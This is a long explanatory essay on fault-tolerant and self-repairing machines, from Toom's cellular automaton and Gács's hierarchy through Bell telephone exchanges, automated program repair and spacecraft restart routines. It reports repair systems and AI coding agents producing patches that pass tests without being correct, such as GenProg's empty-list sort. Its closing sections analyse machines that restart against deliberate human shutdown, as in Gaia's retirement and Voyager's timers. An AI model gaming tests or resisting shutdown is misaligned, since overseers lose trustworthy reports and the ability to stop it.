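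Suppose all the cells should be 0, but a block of nine has wrongly become 1. The diagram shows the block after each step, with # for a wrong cell and north at the top.

```
start     step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4    step 5
# # #     # # .     # . .     . . .     . . .     . . .
# # #     # # #     # # .     # . .     . . .     . . .
# # #     # # #     # # #     # # .     # . .     . . .
```

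The north-eastern corner is corrected first, because its northern and eastern neighbours are both correct and outvote it. The cells to its west and south then have two correct neighbours as well, so they are corrected next. The south-western corner stays wrong longest, since the cells to its north and east are wrong until the fourth step. An n-by-n square disappears in 2n − 1 steps.

The rule removes an island of any shape. Any island fits inside a triangle with one side along the island's western edge, another along its southern edge and a diagonal side facing north-east. A cell just west of the triangle stays correct because it and its northern neighbour are both outside, and a cell just south stays correct because it and its eastern neighbour are. Any wrong cell on the diagonal changes back because its northern and eastern neighbours are both correct. The diagonal therefore moves one cell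 inwards at every step until no wrong cells are left.

The lopsided vote matters because if each cell instead took the majority value among itself and all four neighbours, three of the five values counted by a cell at the corner of a wrong square would be wrong, and without further errors the square would never shrink. Random errors would slowly wear down such squares, but if the errors favoured one value, a large enough island of that value would grow. Under Toom's rule, islands shrink at a constant speed, and rare errors slow the shrinking but don't stop it, even if they all produce the same value.

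An infinite grid can therefore store one bit indefinitely if errors are rare enough. *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (Gács, 2023) cites simulations suggesting that the rule tolerates error rates up to about 6 per cent. Mathematicians can prove this only for far lower rates. The theorem in *A new version of Toom's proof* (Gács, 2021) requires an error rate below 1/(32 × 24^8), or about 3 in 10 trillion.

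The edges of a finite grid can be joined so that a cell on the eastern edge has a neighbour on the western edge. *A Toom rule that increases the thickness of sets* notes that the rule doesn't break up bands of errors that run all the way around such a grid. If a whole row is wrong, for example, each of its cells agrees with its eastern neighbour, so the row stays wrong. Such a band forms only through an unlikely coincidence of errors, and the time for which a finite grid preserves its bit grows exponentially with the grid's size.

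### From memory to computing

In 1984 the computer scientist John Reif noticed that Toom's rule could also protect a computation. He started with a computer made of a single line of cells and replaced each cell with a plane of copies. At every step, the machine first applies Toom's rule within each plane, which removes most of the recent errors, and then applies the original computer's rule across the planes. This three-dimensional machine needs no more steps than the original.

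If the original uses S cells for T steps, the number of copies of each cell grows only as the square of log(ST). For a million cells and a trillion steps, the square of the base-2 logarithm is about 3,600. The number of copies is this figure times a constant that the formula does not specify.

But nobody could build the machine to arbitrary size. Correcting errors generates heat in every cell, and Gács (2008), in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, pointed out that each cell would need its own path for the heat to escape. A large enough solid block has no room for all these paths. The cells must also all update at the same moment, which is unrealistic in a very large machine.

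### Repair that exists only in software

The problem is much harder in one dimension. If a row of cells should be all 0 and a stretch of it becomes 1, the cells where the 0s and 1s meet have no local information showing which are wrong. If each cell takes the majority value among itself and its two neighbours, any stretch of two or more wrong cells stays in place. With an error rate of p, a memory that uses this rule loses its content after about 1/p² steps, or a million steps if p is one in 1,000.

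Many mathematicians conjectured that every one-dimensional automaton eventually forgets its starting state if every local change has some chance of happening by error. Gács refuted this in 1986, building on an informal outline by Georgii Kurdyumov. He gave the cells an organisation that could carry information over long distances and determine which side of a boundary was wrong. Since all the cells follow the same rule, this organisation can exist only in their states, or "software". Errors can damage it like any other data, so it must continually repair itself.

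Gács divided the line into colonies with a fixed number of cells. Every cell stores its address within the colony, a clock reading and a small share of the colony's data. Over a long working period, each colony reads data from its neighbours and computes a new state, and so behaves like one cell of a second, slower automaton. The cells of the second automaton also form colonies, which simulate a third, and so on.

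How the automaton repairs damage depends on its size:

- **A single wrong cell.** Each cell also keeps copies of its neighbours' information, so a majority vote among three cells restores it in one step, according to *Fixed Point Constructions in Tilings and Cellular Automata* (2021).
- **A damaged stretch of a colony.** The cells erase the remains and rebuild the structure from the neighbouring cells. Addresses are easy to restore, because the cell after number 57 must be number 58.
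- **Lost data.** Addresses give no clue to what the data were. The colony now represents a wrong value, which is a single wrong cell of the second automaton, and the cells around it at that level correct it.

A long run of errors can look by chance like part of a valid colony. The rule can't detect this by checking whether neighbouring cells agree, because they do. Gács's later construction therefore ensures that an incomplete colony eventually eliminates itself, even if its cells agree.

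The program for the simulation also needs protection. If the cells stored it as data, errors could destroy it, so Gács built it into the rule that all cells follow. The rule must therefore contain instructions for simulating itself, which seems to lead to the same regress as von Neumann's tape. *A reliable Turing machine* (2021) uses a similar hierarchy to protect a standard theoretical model of a computer. It relates the solution to the recursion theorem of mathematical logic, which shows how a program can refer to its own complete text.

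### What Gács proved and what it costs

Roughly speaking, an error occurs at one level of the hierarchy only if two errors occur close together at the level below. Each level's error rate is therefore about the square of the rate below it. Ignoring constants, a rate of one in 1,000 would become one in a million at the next level, then 10^−12 and 10^−24. If single cells have an error rate of ε, the rate after k levels would be ε^(2^k).

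Because the error rate falls so quickly, even a huge computation needs few levels. With k levels, 2^k must be proportional to the logarithm of the computation's size, meaning its number of cells times its number of steps. Each level multiplies the number of cells by Q, and Q^k is a power of 2^k, so the number of physical cells per original cell grows as a power of the logarithm of the size. The extra running time grows in the same way.

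Gács proved that with a suitable rule and a low enough error rate per cell, a line of cells can perform any computation with an arbitrarily low risk of a wrong result. The permitted error rate doesn't depend on the length of the computation. A finite line can still keep a bit for at most a time exponential in its number of cells, which agrees with Löfgren's finite lifespan. Gács later removed the need for cells to update together and showed that, for tasks such as remembering a bit, the hierarchy can emerge from a line of identical cells.

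The guarantee covers only small error rates. In *A perturbed cellular automaton with two phase transitions for the ergodicity*, Marsan, Sablik and Törmä (2025) note that nobody knows how the known examples behave at intermediate rates, while a high enough rate erases any automaton's memory. They also used Gács's result to construct an automaton that loses its memory when errors are rare, keeps it when they are slightly more common, and loses it again when the rate is close to 1. Lowering the error rate of the parts therefore doesn't always make such a machine more reliable.

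Gács also assumed that errors are transient, changing a cell's state but never the rule it follows, so the theorem doesn't cover cells that fail permanently. Strictly speaking, a hard core remains, consisting of the rule and the cells' ability to keep following it after an error.

### Recent simulations

Few people have tried to run Gács's automaton because it is so complicated. In *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton* (2024), Masumori, Sinapayen and Ikegami simulated part of a simpler version by the mathematician Lawrence Gray. Each cell had 293 bits and five neighbours on either side, and each colony had 271 cells. The simulation covered the repair of addresses and clocks but left out self-simulation, so there was no hierarchy.

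For 500 steps, the simulation replaced the contents of randomly chosen cells with random bits, then stopped adding errors. The line recovered its original state at an error rate of 50 per cent per step, but generally not at 60 per cent. Recovering after the noise stops is easier than surviving constant noise. The paper also describes Gács's automaton as stable against any amount of noise, which is more than he proved.

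In some runs at 60 per cent, the repair returned the cells to perfect order but shifted every address along the line. A mechanism that checks only whether neighbouring cells agree can't detect the shift.

Masumori and colleagues also found mistakes in Gray's published rules. One pair of conditions was circular, and part of the self-simulation required a cell to read another cell outside its range. They saw no easy way to fix the second problem in Gray's version, although Gács's version doesn't have it. The hierarchy would also run slowly. In Gray's version, a colony's clock counts 34,688 steps before it restarts. If a colony takes that long to simulate one step and every level works the same way, one step two levels above the bottom takes about 1.2 billion bottom-level steps.

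Other researchers have looked for simpler rules. *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata* (2025) used machine learning to search for automata that remember despite errors, and found robust memories in 37 of 1,000 training runs. These memories kept working when the cells no longer updated at the same time. The evidence comes from simulation rather than a proof like Toom's, but it suggests that such rules are not extremely rare.

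*Quantum Memory and Autonomous Computation in Two Dimensions* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its cells store a clock reading and their position within a block, much like the cells in Gács's colonies, and Toom's rule repairs this information. The organisation is much easier to maintain in two dimensions because errors in it form islands that shrink by themselves.

### Spare parts and closure

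All these automata repair information and never run out of cells. A physical machine wears out, and even perfect repair ends when the last spare is gone. To last indefinitely, it would need complete closure, which means making new parts, the tools that make those parts, and the materials for both.

In the summer of 1980, NASA brought together 18 university educators and 15 of its engineers for a ten-week study of automation in space. Part of the resulting report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), describes factories on the Moon that could build copies of themselves. A contemporary quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) said the idea already had "acid-tongued opponents as well as supporters".

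In one of the two designs, machines would mine lunar soil, refine it into sheets and bars, make these into parts and assemble another factory. Each factory would build three copies and then switch to useful products, so three generations would give 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 factories. One factory might need gigawatts of power from tens of square kilometres of solar cells. The factory's control system would run its copies until they had their own, and people could override it at any time. The other design was a 100-ton "seed" that would grow outwards into a larger factory.

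The study proposed developing such a system in four phases, each with less outside help:

1. A robot assembles a duplicate of itself from ready-made parts and copies its program into it. The duplicate must then build another, to show that it has inherited the ability.
2. The robot also assembles useful products from ready-made parts.
3. People supply only metal bars, sheets and ingots, so the system has to make all its parts, including those of the machines that make parts.
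4. The system starts from minerals and soil.

The third phase requires parts closure, which means the factory can make every part it contains. This is hard to ensure because a machine that makes bearings, for example, may contain a part that nothing in the factory can make. The fourth phase also requires materials closure, which means extracting every necessary element and chemical from the ground. The team thought both were plausible but didn't demonstrate either. To demonstrate parts closure alone, it would have had to list every screw, spring and washer in the factory and show that the factory could make each one.

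The study took its closure figures from earlier work on manufacturing in space, which estimated that specific systems that did not replicate could reach 90 to 96 per cent. The remaining 4 to 10 per cent would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. If closure is c by mass, each ton of imports supports 1/(1 − c) tons of machinery, or 10 tons at 90 per cent closure and 25 tons at 96. A fixed stock of vitamin parts therefore lasts much longer than the same mass of complete spares, but it still runs out. These figures are less encouraging for a self-repairing computer, because it is made mainly of microelectronics, which would have to be imported.

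The team recommended that NASA start at once on a laboratory demonstration and put an automated factory on the Moon early in the twenty-first century, but no such factory exists. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024), from Columbia University, describes a more recent step towards machines that maintain their own bodies. The robots consist of motorised bars that can join together, and they grow by taking in bars from their surroundings or from other robots. People still make the bars, so in NASA's terms the robots have no parts closure and, like von Neumann's automaton in its reservoir, depend on a supply of finished components.

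## What held self-repair back

By the early 1970s, lack of theory was no longer the main obstacle to self-repairing computers. In *A Study of Fault-Tolerant Computing*, Neumann, Goldberg and colleagues (1972) listed 33 systems and designs meant to survive faults, and found no fundamental gap in knowledge that would stop engineers from building more (this Neumann is Peter Neumann of the Stanford Research Institute, not John von Neumann). But Lim (1977), at NASA's Ames Research Center, reported in *Fault-Tolerant Computing* that commercial systems still made little use of fault-tolerance methods.

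### The price of duplicate equipment

Fault tolerance commonly multiplied the cost of hardware by two, three or four, according to Neumann and colleagues. The total overhead could be higher, because recovery programs took up memory and running time. On a spacecraft, the extra equipment also added volume, weight and power consumption. NASA's *Spaceborne Digital Computer Systems* (1971) attributes the limited use of redundancy in early space projects to these penalties. STAR's designers also had to simplify its flight version because of these penalties.

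Whether the extra hardware was worth buying depended on how much a failure would cost. Lim explained that most commercial users could tolerate an occasional failure, while those who couldn't, such as banks, generally ran two systems. A company whose computer broke down once a month and took two hours to repair would lose about 0.3 per cent of its computing time, and few companies would double their hardware spending to avoid that.

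Redundancy made more sense where it needed little extra hardware, as in computer memory. Lim considered a memory of 65,536 chips, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing in any hour. It would run for only 15 hours between failures. An error-correcting code, which adds enough check digits to each word to show which digit is wrong, would extend this to 405 hours if technicians repaired the first failure before a second occurred. A word of 64 binary digits needs seven check digits, because six have only 64 patterns, too few to identify one wrong digit among 70. This makes the memory about 11 per cent larger, whereas triplication would add 200 per cent.

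Designers could also save money by guaranteeing less. The University of California at Berkeley was building PRIME, a time-sharing computer with five processors and no idle spares. If a unit failed, PRIME would disconnect it and continue with the rest. Its designers hoped it would almost never fall below 75 per cent of full capacity, and they estimated the extra hardware at less than 10 per cent of the total cost. But they did not guarantee that a program running when a fault occurred would keep its data intact. PRIME was unfinished, so nobody had yet tested these figures in use.

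### Repair circuits with faults of their own

Every spare needs extra wiring, which can also fail. NASA noted that the reliability of equipment made from good integrated circuits depended partly on how many connections it had, especially connector pins. Designers therefore tended to duplicate whole memories or processors rather than many small units.

Repair equipment also needs maintenance. Bell Telephone Laboratories faced this problem with No. 1 ESS, a computer-controlled telephone exchange. In *No. 1 ESS Maintenance Plan* (1964), Downing, Nowak and Tuomenoksa wrote that a designer choosing between a checking circuit and a program for the same job must count the cost of maintaining the circuit. Programs also took work, and according to Neumann and colleagues, diagnostics made up half of all the programs in Bell's electronic exchanges.

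Recovery circuits are hard to test because they act so rarely. A fault in the switch that connects a spare does no harm until the machine needs the spare. Suppose such a switch fails once in ten years on average. If technicians test it once a year, there is about a 5 per cent chance that it is already broken when a unit fails. Weekly tests reduce this to 0.1 per cent. A realistic test has to create faults on purpose. PRIME's designers wanted to do this in the error detectors and the rarely used switching logic, but found it a difficult requirement for the hardware to meet.

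A machine that recovers well can also mask its builders' mistakes. Time's *Resourceful Machine* describes tests of an earlier Bell exchange in Morris, Illinois, during which engineers noticed the machine using an emergency procedure that nobody had programmed. They traced this to a wire accidentally connected to a terminal that led nowhere. Ray Ketchledge, who directed the laboratory, said the open wire should have stopped the system, but the machine had combined several of its programs to avoid using the wire. He thought this behaviour followed indirectly from the machine's instructions, though Time playfully suggested that the exchange had developed a personality. If the engineers had not noticed the odd procedure, the wiring mistake would have remained, just as a dead unit can go unnoticed when a majority vote masks its errors.

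Faulty recovery kept Bell's telephone exchanges out of service for longer than faulty hardware did. Toy (1978), in *Fault-Tolerant Design of Local ESS Processors*, attributed 35 per cent of the exchange processors' downtime to deficiencies in recovery, such as failing to detect a fault or to assemble a working system around it. Hardware, which Bell had duplicated, accounted for only 20 per cent. These figures leave out all the faults that the exchanges survived, so they don't show that the exchanges would have done better without automatic recovery.

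### Better parts

Integrated circuits made duplicate equipment smaller and cheaper, but they also made single computers more reliable, so fewer users needed a duplicate. NASA's 1971 figures for a medium-sized computer were about 500 hours between failures with commercial parts, 2,000 with military parts and 10,000 with the most reliable parts. The Apollo guidance computer reached about 13,000 hours. Its makers used only one type of logic gate and tested and screened their parts extensively. At that failure rate, a single computer has about a 1.8 per cent chance of failing during a ten-day flight.

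NASA warned that redundancy wasn't always the best use of weight and power. Engineers could sometimes get a more reliable system by putting the same weight and power into one good computer, which was often easier to check before launch. The Apollo computer could restart its program after a brief loss of power and certain other errors, which gave it some of the benefits of self-repair without a spare processor.

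The case for a single computer was strongest for short missions and small machines. On JPL's planned 100,000-hour journey to the outer planets, a computer with Apollo's failure rate would have had about one chance in 2,000 of surviving. Lim calculated that a small memory with 64 of the chips in the earlier example would run for 15,600 hours between failures, about a thousand times as long as the large memory. He thought full-scale fault tolerance might not be worth its cost in small computers, but was surprised to find it almost absent from the largest ones, such as the CRAY-1.

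Cheap circuits later made some kinds of checking more attractive. Toy described how Bell built error detection into the No. 3A processor, which entered service in 1975. Earlier exchanges ran two processors in step to detect a fault, then needed another test to find which one was faulty. The No. 3A could detect its own faults, so a second processor could stand by without duplicating all its work.

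### The machine diagnoses and a person repairs

Telephone exchanges had to work continuously, but unlike spacecraft, they could be reached by technicians. Bell therefore automated fault detection, switching to backup equipment, and diagnosis, but left people to replace the parts. The first commercial No. 1 ESS exchange opened in Succasunna, New Jersey, on 30 May 1965, according to Bell Laboratories Record (1965).

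Downing and colleagues set a limit of two hours' downtime in 40 years, an average of three minutes a year. They also wanted the exchange to mishandle no more than 0.02 per cent of calls. To meet these targets, Bell duplicated every unit whose failure would affect a substantial number of customers. The two main processors, called central controls, each contained about 45,000 diodes and 13,500 transistors. The two processors ran in step and compared their work at selected internal points.

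If the results differed, both central controls ran test programs to find which was faulty. If both passed, the exchange recorded a transient fault and resumed handling calls. Otherwise it disconnected the faulty control, usually within a few milliseconds.

A badly damaged central control might be unable to hand over to the other one, so after 40 milliseconds a separate timer started a circuit that tried different combinations of processors, program memories and connecting wires. Each combination had to run a "maze" program with only one correct path. If the processor left that path, it failed to reset a second timer, and the circuit moved on to the next combination in less than a millisecond.

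Once calls were flowing again, the exchange tested the disconnected unit and printed the results. A technician looked them up in a dictionary, which gave the location of the faulty circuit package, and plugged in a replacement. Toy explained that to compile the dictionary for the Morris exchange, engineers had inserted more than 50,000 known faults into its control unit and recorded the test results for each. Time reported that the book had 1,290 pages and that its user didn't need to know what the faulty part did. For No. 1 ESS, engineers replaced each plug-in package with a simulator that imitated its possible faults one at a time. This method relied on the single-error principle, since two simultaneous faults could produce a result not in the dictionary.

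Two central controls were enough because people could repair a failed one quickly. Downing and colleagues allowed the pair about one hour of downtime in 40 years and assumed that each repair took two hours. They calculated that each central control had to run for 1,200 hours between failures, which meant it would be out of service about 1/600 of the time. If the two failed independently, both would be out (1/600)² of the time, or one hour in 360,000, which is about 41 years. A single central control would be out for 584 hours in 40 years. Even with two, downtime would rise to about 140 hours if each repair took a day.

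Toy gave a formula for the average time until both units are out. With failure rate λ and repair rate μ (one divided by the repair time), it is

μ/(2λ²).

If each central control failed once every 1,200 hours on average and took two hours to repair, a pair would run for an average of 360,000 hours, or about 41 years, before both were down at once. Without technicians, the same pair would last 1,800 hours, or 75 days. To reach 41 years without human repair, an exchange would need 300 central controls, even if unused spares never aged and every replacement succeeded. Bell could get the same result with two central controls, a stock of circuit packages and a prompt technician.

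The downtime estimate depended on uncertain data about parts. One set of assumed failure rates gave 360 hours between failures, or about 11 hours of downtime in 40 years, while another gave 1,800 hours between failures, or about 26 minutes of downtime. The estimate also assumed that diagnosis and switching always worked. When the exchanges entered service, many stopped because of hardware and software mistakes or inexperienced staff. The outage rate fell as Bell corrected the designs and the staff learned. By 1978, more than 1,000 No. 1 exchanges served over 15 million subscribers.

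The people who made this arrangement affordable also caused many of its failures. Toy attributed about 30 per cent of processor downtime to human error. For example, a technician repairing the standby processor might pull a package out of the working one. Software accounted for another 15 per cent. Neumann and colleagues mentioned a ten-hour stoppage at one No. 1 exchange, five times the downtime it was allowed in 40 years. Hardware trouble started the stoppage, and maintenance staff made it worse.

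Bell later automated a little more of the work. Its 1A processor, which entered service in 1976, could have up to 20 program memories that shared two spares. If one failed, the machine loaded a copy of its contents from disk into a spare in less than a second. *1A Processor Maintenance Software* explains that the system usually detected a fault and rearranged itself within a few milliseconds, without affecting calls. The system then helped the maintenance staff find and correct the fault, but a person still had to replace the part.

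### Tandem's backup programs

Tandem Computers, which James Treybig and colleagues founded in California in 1974, sold a similar arrangement to banks and other businesses. Its computers had several processors and ran two copies of each important program on separate processors. The working copy regularly sent its state to the backup. If the working copy's processor stopped, the backup continued from the last state it had received. A technician could then replace the failed board while the computer kept running.

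Tandem's Jim Gray analysed failures at customers' sites in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985). Excluding the early troubles of new products, he attributed 42 per cent of failures to administration (including operation and maintenance), 25 per cent to software, 18 per cent to hardware, and 14 per cent to surroundings such as the power supply. The average system ran for 11 years between reported failures. As in Bell's figures, hardware was no longer the main problem once it had backups.

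A backup can get a machine past many design faults without correcting them, even when it runs the same program. Gray looked at 132 software faults in the programs that managed printing and found that the backup also failed in only one case. The other faults depended on details such as timing, so a second attempt under slightly different conditions succeeded. He called these faults "Heisenbugs" and the repeatable kind "Bohrbugs". In a 1995 study of Tandem's operating system, Inhwan Lee and Ravishankar Iyer found a lower success rate, with the backup surviving about 75 per cent of reported software faults that had stopped a processor.

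### The failure of Ariane 5

A repeatable design fault destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. The rocket had two units for measuring its motion, one in use and one in reserve, with identical hardware and software. The inquiry board, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, reported that both units failed for the same reason within a tenth of a second of each other.

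Ariane 5 used software that engineers had taken from Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit form that could not hold values above 32,767. The number stayed within range on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, and the number became too large. The calculation failed, although it served no purpose after lift-off. The backup unit detected the error and shut down. The working unit then did the same and sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket turned too sharply and broke up.

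The board attributed the decision to shut down a unit after such an error to the Ariane programme's habit of considering only random hardware failures. Shutting down one unit and relying on the other is sensible when a random failure has damaged only one, but here the fault was in the design, so the rule shut down both.

### Independently written programs

A different program might not contain the same mistake. In 1977 Avižienis, who had designed STAR, and Liming Chen proposed that several teams write programs from the same specification so that a computer could vote on the results. But the majority formula applies only if the versions fail independently. Programmers may find the same parts of a problem difficult, and a mistake in the specification can end up in every version.

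John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed 9,656 times.

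Knight and Leveson found that at least two versions of a program failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. They rejected the assumption of independence and found that different programmers had sometimes made equivalent logical mistakes.

Voting still reduced failures. An average version failed on about 698 inputs in a million. Knight and Leveson's counts of joint failures imply that a majority vote would fail on about 37 in a million, averaged over all 2,925 possible groups of three. This is 19 times better than a single version, but if the versions had failed independently, the figure would have been about one. An engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the risk by a factor of more than 30.

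Advocates of diverse design, including Avižienis's group, objected that the students had not followed the careful development process the method required, and that the acceptance tests were too weak for a program meant to resemble safety-critical software. Avižienis's group later had six teams write an aircraft landing program in six programming languages, and reported few shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had never called the method useless, and had claimed only that engineers could not assume the versions would fail independently. This narrower claim is hard to dispute, because even if better methods reduce the number of shared mistakes, as they may, someone still has to measure how often the versions fail together.

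### Why repairing a program is different

Replacing hardware restores a known good copy. STAR's spare processors had the same design as the ones they replaced, and Bell's 1A processor reloaded its memories from a stored program. Both machines could complete these repairs without a record of what their users wanted the program to achieve.

A program with a design fault may have no correct copy to restore, unless an earlier version lacked the fault. Many changes could make the symptom disappear, and most would break something else. A person or program making the repair needs some way to tell whether the changed program does what it should. A precise specification can provide this, but few programs have a complete one. Automatic repair usually relies on tests, which check the program's behaviour on particular examples.

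GenProg, from the University of Virginia and the University of New Mexico, was an influential system for repairing programs automatically. It started with a program, a test that the program failed and others that it passed. It then deleted or moved statements, or copied them from elsewhere in the same program, ran the tests on each variant and made new variants from the most successful ones. In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), Claire Le Goues and colleagues reported that GenProg had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs, at an average computing cost of $8 per repair.

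Zichao Qi, Fan Long and colleagues at MIT re-examined GenProg's repairs in 2015. Some of the test scripts contained mistakes, such as checking whether a program finished normally but not whether its output was right. After the team corrected these mistakes, the patches for 37 of the 55 bugs failed even the tests that GenProg had used. GenProg had produced correct patches for only two bugs. Most of the other patches removed some of the program's functions, and some introduced security holes. Qi and colleagues then built a system that could only remove functions, and it produced at least as many correct patches as GenProg.

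In one anecdote, GenProg's developers gave it a sorting program to repair and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. This passed the tests because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

### AI systems that repair programs

Systems built on language models now do much better. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch security flaws without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software, and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied patches for 11. Each task cost about $152 on average.

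The contest gave strong evidence that programs can repair some design faults in other programs, but it also had an unusually clear standard for success. An input that exploited a flaw showed that the flaw existed, and a patch had to block that input without breaking the software's normal functions. The organisers knew where they had planted the flaws and could prepare tests for them. Repairs to ordinary bugs are often harder to judge because people may disagree about what the program should do.

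Coding agents, which are AI systems that edit programs and run tests by themselves, take on this wider range of work. In a study published in March 2026, the research organisation METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review patches from such agents. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the automatic tests. Some patches were wrong or broke other code, while others fell short of the project's quality standards. The tests had clearly left out things that the maintainers cared about. The agents dated from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

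Tests can also reject correct work. AI developers widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source projects, to compare coding systems. Software developers had screened the set in 2024 to remove unsuitable problems and unfair tests. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the problems that its models had often failed to solve. At least 82 of them (59.4 per cent) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required details that the problem description didn't mention, such as a particular function name.

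OpenAI audited only problems that models often failed, so the share of faulty tests in the whole set may be lower, but 82 problems are still 16 per cent of the set. The audit also found that leading models' training data included some of the problems, so a high score could partly reflect memorisation. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability. A repair system that relied on the faulty tests would discard a correct patch and keep changing the program until it matched the mistake in the test.

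## When a human command looks like a fault

A machine that recovers from interruptions needs some way to distinguish a breakdown from a deliberate stop. When JPL's engineers briefly cut STAR's power during a game of blackjack, the computer restarted and kept playing. It would have done the same if they had cut the power to end the game, because a restart routine that responds only to the loss of power will restart the machine whether the loss was accidental or deliberate.

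Whether such a routine is worth having depends on how often people cause the interruptions and on what a wrong guess costs. Let q be the share of interruptions that are deliberate, D the cost of staying off after an accident, and H the cost of restarting against someone's wishes. Always restarting is better than never restarting if (1 − q)D is greater than qH, which means

q < D/(D + H).

If a distant spacecraft stays off after a fault, the whole mission is lost, while restarting after a deliberate shutdown usually does little harm. If the loss from staying off is 99 times the harm from restarting, the spacecraft should restart unless more than 99 per cent of interruptions are deliberate. In a factory, a worker may have cut the power to a press to clear a jam, and restarting it could crush the worker's hand. If that harm is 99 times the loss from staying off, the press should stay off even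 if only 2 per cent of interruptions are deliberate. Industrial machines therefore usually wait for someone to press a start button after the power returns.

When the European Space Agency (ESA) retired its star-mapping spacecraft Gaia on 27 March 2025, it had to overcome the spacecraft's restart routine. ESA's *Farewell, Gaia! Spacecraft operations come to an end* (2025) explains that Gaia had several backup systems to reboot it after a radiation storm, a micrometeorite impact or a loss of contact with Earth. According to ESA's *Spacecraft passivation*, Gaia might have tried to reboot after the operators switched it off. Sunlight on its solar panels could have started it transmitting again years later.

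The operators therefore disabled the layers of redundancy one by one. They switched off the instruments and other equipment, then deliberately corrupted the onboard software so that it could never restart. They overwrote some of the backup software with the names of about 1,500 people who had worked on the mission. They shut down the radio and central computer last, presumably because they needed both to send the remaining commands. This worked because they knew the design thoroughly and still had a radio link. If the link had failed first, Gaia would have treated the loss of contact as another fault and tried to recover.

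### Safe mode and when designers forbid it

Many spacecraft deal with uncertainty by entering a safe mode, in which they typically switch off nonessential equipment, turn their solar panels towards the Sun, keep a radio link open and wait for people to decide what to do. The two Voyagers respond similarly to serious errors in their command computers. According to Ludwig and Taylor's *Voyager Telecommunications*, the spacecraft halts the current sequence of commands, puts the computer into a known quiet state and waits for the ground to act.

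Waiting for human operators to restore a machine can delay its work. Deep Space 1, a NASA spacecraft for testing new technology, went into safe mode on 6 May 1999, and its team needed about a week to restore it fully. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) reports that this delay and the preparations for an asteroid encounter reduced the time available for the experiment from three weeks to one.

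Sometimes a spacecraft can't wait for instructions from Earth. To enter orbit around a planet, it has to fire its engine at the right moment to slow down enough for the planet's gravity to capture it. If it enters safe mode and shuts the engine down, it flies past. When NASA's Cassini reached Saturn in 2004, the engine had to burn for about 96 minutes, and a radio signal took about 84 minutes to reach Earth. If a fault had occurred during the burn, a reply from the ground could not have reached Cassini before the burn was due to end.

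For manoeuvres like this, designers disable safe mode or limit the faults that can trigger it. The spacecraft switches to backup equipment if it has to and then resumes the burn. New Horizons used a similar arrangement when it flew past Pluto in July 2015. It had gone into safe mode ten days earlier, but if a fault had occurred during the flyby, its computer would have dealt with it and returned to the planned observations without waiting for instructions from Earth.

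A spacecraft is hardest to stop during a manoeuvre in which stopping would do the most damage. Its operators can accept this because they chose the manoeuvre in advance and know when its special rules will end.

### Voyager 2's receivers in 1978

The absence of commands can also trigger a spacecraft's fault response, even when nothing is broken. Each Voyager carries two radio receivers and uses one at a time. A timer restarts whenever the spacecraft detects a valid command. If the timer runs out, the program treats this as a failure in the receiving equipment and switches to backup units one after another until a command gets through.

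The program detects only that no commands are arriving, which is not direct evidence of a broken receiver. Ludwig and Taylor point out that a mistake by the controllers or trouble at a ground station can also trigger the program.

On 6 April 1978 this program switched Voyager 2 from its main receiver to its backup. By the usual account, the main receiver was still working, but the controllers were busy with a problem on Voyager 1 and hadn't sent Voyager 2 a command for a week. The backup, however, couldn't follow changes in the frequency of the incoming signal because a capacitor had failed. The frequency changes on every pass because the Earth's rotation moves the transmitting antenna towards or away from the spacecraft.

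The controllers ordered Voyager 2 back to its main receiver, which failed soon afterwards. They could no longer command the spacecraft to use its backup, so they had to wait seven days for the timer to run out again. The program then switched back to the damaged backup, and they could make contact. If the usual account is right, the program switched receivers both times because no commands had arrived, but the main receiver had failed only the second time.

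Voyager 2 has used the damaged receiver ever since. A healthy receiver accepts signals over a range of about 100,000 hertz, but this one needs a signal within about 100 hertz of its natural frequency. A temperature change of a quarter of a degree shifts that frequency by about 100 hertz. Engineers have to adjust the transmission for the Earth's motion and test for the right frequency about twice a week. After a change that affects the spacecraft's temperature, they may wait up to three days before sending any commands, and an order to stop would be delayed in the same way.

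During the later interstellar mission, the controllers usually sent each Voyager a command once a week just to reset the timer. If no command arrives in time, the program tries four times to restore reception. It then stops trying, and the spacecraft follows a backup mission stored on board, which starts two weeks after the first attempt. In this mission, the spacecraft sends scientific data to Earth until it stops operating. The designers decided that a spacecraft out of contact should continue its work, so people can't end a Voyager's mission by no longer sending it commands.

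Commands can be mistakes too. In July 2023 controllers accidentally turned Voyager 2's antenna away from Earth and lost contact. Digital Trends' *NASA accidentally loses contact with legendary Voyager 2* reported that NASA expected to regain contact through a manoeuvre that the spacecraft performs several times a year to correct its orientation. A powerful transmission from Australia reached Voyager 2 before the manoeuvre was due, but the manoeuvre would have undone a human command, and everyone would have welcomed that.

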